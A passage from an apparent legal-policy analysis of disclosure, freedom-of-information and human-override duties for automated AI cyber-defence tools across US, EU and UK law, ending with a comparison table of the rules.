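The memorandum requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It keeps commanders and agency heads accountable for lawful use. It does not require a person to approve each automated response, and nobody outside the government can enforce the memorandum in court.

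The memorandum is much more specific about suppliers. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable, degrade or block an AI system their missions depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must generally end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but can grant waivers of up to a year. The hospital has to negotiate any such protection itself.

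A second memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), signed a week later, lets the director of the NSA order another agency to take "any lawful action" on a national security system that faces a substantial threat. The director could therefore order containment even if the system's owner opposed it. Agencies must also list their national security systems every year and make the lists available to the director, but the lists only have to include the number of systems, with no separate entry for AI.

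### Freedom-of-information requests

Anyone can ask a US federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). A request to a veterans' hospital might seek its detection thresholds, its supplier's test results and last year's number of wrongful containments. Four of the Act's nine exemptions are most relevant:

- Exemption 1 protects properly classified information.
- Exemption 3 protects information that another statute keeps secret, such as critical infrastructure information that companies voluntarily share with the Department of Homeland Security.
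- Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information.
- Exemption 7(E) protects law enforcement techniques and guidelines if releasing them could help people break the law.

Agencies once relied on Exemption 2 for sensitive security details as well. The Supreme Court ended this in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011) by holding that the exemption covers only records about personnel matters. The Navy had used it to withhold maps showing the potential effects of explosions at a weapons base. Congress then passed a statute that lets the Defense Department, after weighing the public interest, withhold certain information about the security of its critical infrastructure.

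The hospital has no such statute for its own thresholds. Its lawyers would probably turn to Exemption 7(E), but would first have to show that staff compiled the record for law enforcement purposes. Justice Alito suggested in *Milner* that preventing crime could count as a law enforcement purpose, and some courts have agreed. The supplier's test results might come under Exemption 4. The number of wrongful containments fits none of the four exemptions well, because it doesn't reveal a technique or belong to a supplier.

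The agency may also withhold most exempt information only if it reasonably foresees harm from releasing it. It must release any part of a record that it can separate from the protected parts. But FOIA doesn't require an agency to create records. If nobody at the hospital counted wrongful containments, a requester might get only heavily redacted logs, or nothing.

### Incident reports that expose defences

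An organisation may have to disclose a serious incident even if its defensive tool is exempt from every AI rule. The EU's NIS2 Directive, applied through national laws, covers many large organisations in essential sectors, including hospitals. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. The final report gives the likely cause and the measures taken in response, which may reveal how the defence works. It goes to a national authority or response team, not to the public.

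NIS2 may also apply when the defence causes the harm, because it defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services, whether or not there is an attacker. If a hospital's tool mistakes a migration for ransomware and severely disrupts patient care, the hospital may have to report its own wrongful containment. If someone reversed the isolation within five minutes, the incident would probably fall below the reporting threshold. The directive doesn't require organisations to supply information if disclosure would harm a member state's essential security interests.

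Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report any actively exploited vulnerability in their products within 24 hours of learning about it. They must report it to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and must also inform affected users. These duties would apply to a gap like the one in Cylance's product only once there was reliable evidence that attackers had used it.

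While legislators were drafting the Act, dozens of security specialists warned in an open letter that early reports would create a store of unpatched flaws for spies and criminals to target. In exceptional cases, the final version lets a response team delay passing a report to its counterparts. Products made exclusively for national security or defence are exempt.

US securities law requires a more public disclosure. Under a rule the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023, a listed company must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material (important to investors). A listed hospital chain would have to describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and effects. It may omit technical details if disclosing them would impede its response, so it would not have to explain its containment rules. But an intruder could still learn from the filing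 that the company had noticed the break-in.

The US Attorney General can delay the filing for up to 30 days if immediate disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The Attorney General can extend the delay by 30 days, and in extraordinary national security cases by another 60. The company can't grant itself this delay, and after 120 days only the SEC can allow more time. Unlike most of the other exemptions, this one has a named decision-maker and an end date.

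### The UK's algorithmic transparency standard

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template for publishing how a public body uses an algorithm. Government policy requires central departments, and certain other bodies that deliver public services, to complete it for tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact with the public directly. Each record describes the tool's purpose, data and risks, how people can appeal, and how staff review its output, though the standard doesn't require human oversight.

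The standard will often not cover a tool that isolates servers on an internal network, because the tool makes no decision about a member of the public. It is more likely to cover one that blocks people's access to a benefits website. Departments can withhold all or part of a record on grounds similar to those in the Freedom of Information Act 2000, such as national security, crime prevention and commercial confidentiality. The policy is not a statute, and departments were slow to follow it. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that departments had published only 33 records by January 2025.

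The UK's freedom-of-information law is broader in one respect, because it covers NHS hospitals. A patient could ask one how many wrongful containments it recorded. The hospital could refuse if the answer would harm crime prevention and the public interest in secrecy outweighed the public interest in disclosure. It should usually have to disclose a yearly total, but should be able to withhold a list of the machines that the system isolates without approval.

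The same law doesn't cover GCHQ, which includes the NCSC. A hospital is also exempt from releasing information that came from the NCSC or relates to the NCSC. If Cyber Shield wrongly blocked the hospital's medicines service, the public might therefore be able to learn how long the service was down but not why the NCSC had blocked it.

### How wide the exemptions should be

The first argument for broad exemptions is that disclosures are hard to judge one at a time. An inventory entry may look harmless alone, but the complete inventory could show an adversary which twenty agencies have no automated defence. Officials also can't take back information once they have released it. A fixed exemption for national security systems is also easy to apply during an attack, when nobody has time to debate whether a rule covers a particular server.

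NSPM-11 claims that earlier rules slowed AI adoption while competitors used the technology with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), argues that NSM-25 "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates". These are the government's own reasons for replacing a predecessor's policy, and neither document gives an example of a cyber defence that failed because of a disclosure or oversight rule.

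Critics of broad exemptions object that the remaining promises are too vague to check. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US campaign group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that NSPM-11 gives agencies little guidance on how to protect the rights it mentions. The agency that benefits from an exemption often also decides whether it applies. A broad exemption also keeps harmless facts secret, such as a yearly total, along with dangerous ones.

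The case for broad exemptions is fairly strong for duties to publish but much weaker for duties to keep humans in control. Hiding a threshold from the public can protect a defence, but an attacker gains nothing merely because a cleared officer can stop that defence. The need for speed may justify acting without prior approval, but it doesn't justify making the action irreversible. Article 2(3) and the exclusion in M-25-21 nevertheless remove both kinds of duty.

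A narrower exemption could let an agency withhold sensitive details from the public but still require it to maintain an override, keep complete logs and report wrongful containments to cleared overseers. It would cost more to run because the overseers need clearances and expertise. The public would also have to rely on those overseers, so yearly totals should stay public by default.

### Responses that no duty reaches

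Several common automated responses fall outside all the duties of disclosure and override described here:

- *A short isolation at a private hospital.* The tool is probably not high-risk in the EU, and the interruption is too small to report under NIS2. In the United States, M-25-21 doesn't apply to private hospitals.
- *A wrongly dismissed alert.* Nobody has to disclose it unless the attack later becomes a reportable incident.
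- *A blocked outside address.* The people who share that address usually have no right to an explanation or a human review.
- *A response on a system used exclusively for national security.* The AI Act doesn't apply in the EU. In the United States, NSPM-11 requires controllability but no public record.
- *A national block by an intelligence agency.* In the UK, neither the transparency standard nor freedom-of-information law would make the NCSC explain it or let the hospital lift it.

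A patient who is harmed might still sue for negligence, and the hospital might have a contract claim against its supplier. In the United States, the HIPAA health privacy rules also require hospitals to have a procedure for obtaining necessary electronic records in an emergency. The rules don't mention automated containment in that requirement, but a hospital that can't reach its charts after a wrongful isolation may have difficulty showing that its procedure works.

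Lawyers often recommend more than these rules require. Legal 500's *Responding To AI-Driven Cyber Incidents* (2026), a client alert from October, advises organisations to automate initial containment, keep human oversight for high-impact decisions, and prepare shutdown controls in advance. The alert presents these steps as good practice and cites no statute that requires them.

The table gives the position in December 2026. The SEC entry describes the rule as adopted in 2023.

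| Rule | Who is covered | What must be disclosed, and to whom | Is human intervention required? | Security exemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI; probably not a tool used solely for cybersecurity | Instructions, accuracy and limits, to the deployer | Yes, the ability to override and stop; no general prior approval | Exclusively military, defence or national security uses |
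| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations that let software alone make significant decisions about people | Meaningful information about the decision's logic, to the person | On request, where the decision rests on contract or consent | National security activities; further limits in national law |
| M-25-21 | US federal agencies | AI inventory and waivers, to the public | Yes for high-impact AI, unless waived | National security systems; no inventory from the Defense Department or intelligence agencies |
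| NSPM-11 | US national security agencies | Reporting rules due in September 2026, apparently unpublished | Systems must be controllable; no approval of each action | Classified annex |
| US FOIA | US federal agencies | Existing records, to anyone who asks | No | Exemptions 1, 3 and 7(E); Exemption 4 for commercial secrets |
| NIS2 | Many organisations in essential sectors, including hospitals | Significant incidents and their likely causes, to a national authority or response team | No | Information whose disclosure would harm essential security interests |
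| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties | Manufacturers of digital products | Exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents, to a response team, ENISA and affected users | No | Products made exclusively for national security or defence |
| SEC incident rule | Companies listed in the United States | Material incidents and their effects, to the public | No | Delay by the Attorney General, normally up to 120 days in total |
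| UK transparency standard | Central departments and some other public bodies | Purpose, data, risks and oversight of certain tools, to the public | No, only a description of it | National security and crime prevention, among others |
| UK Freedom of Information Act | Public bodies, including NHS hospitals but not GCHQ | Existing information, to anyone who asks | No | Security bodies, national security and crime prevention |
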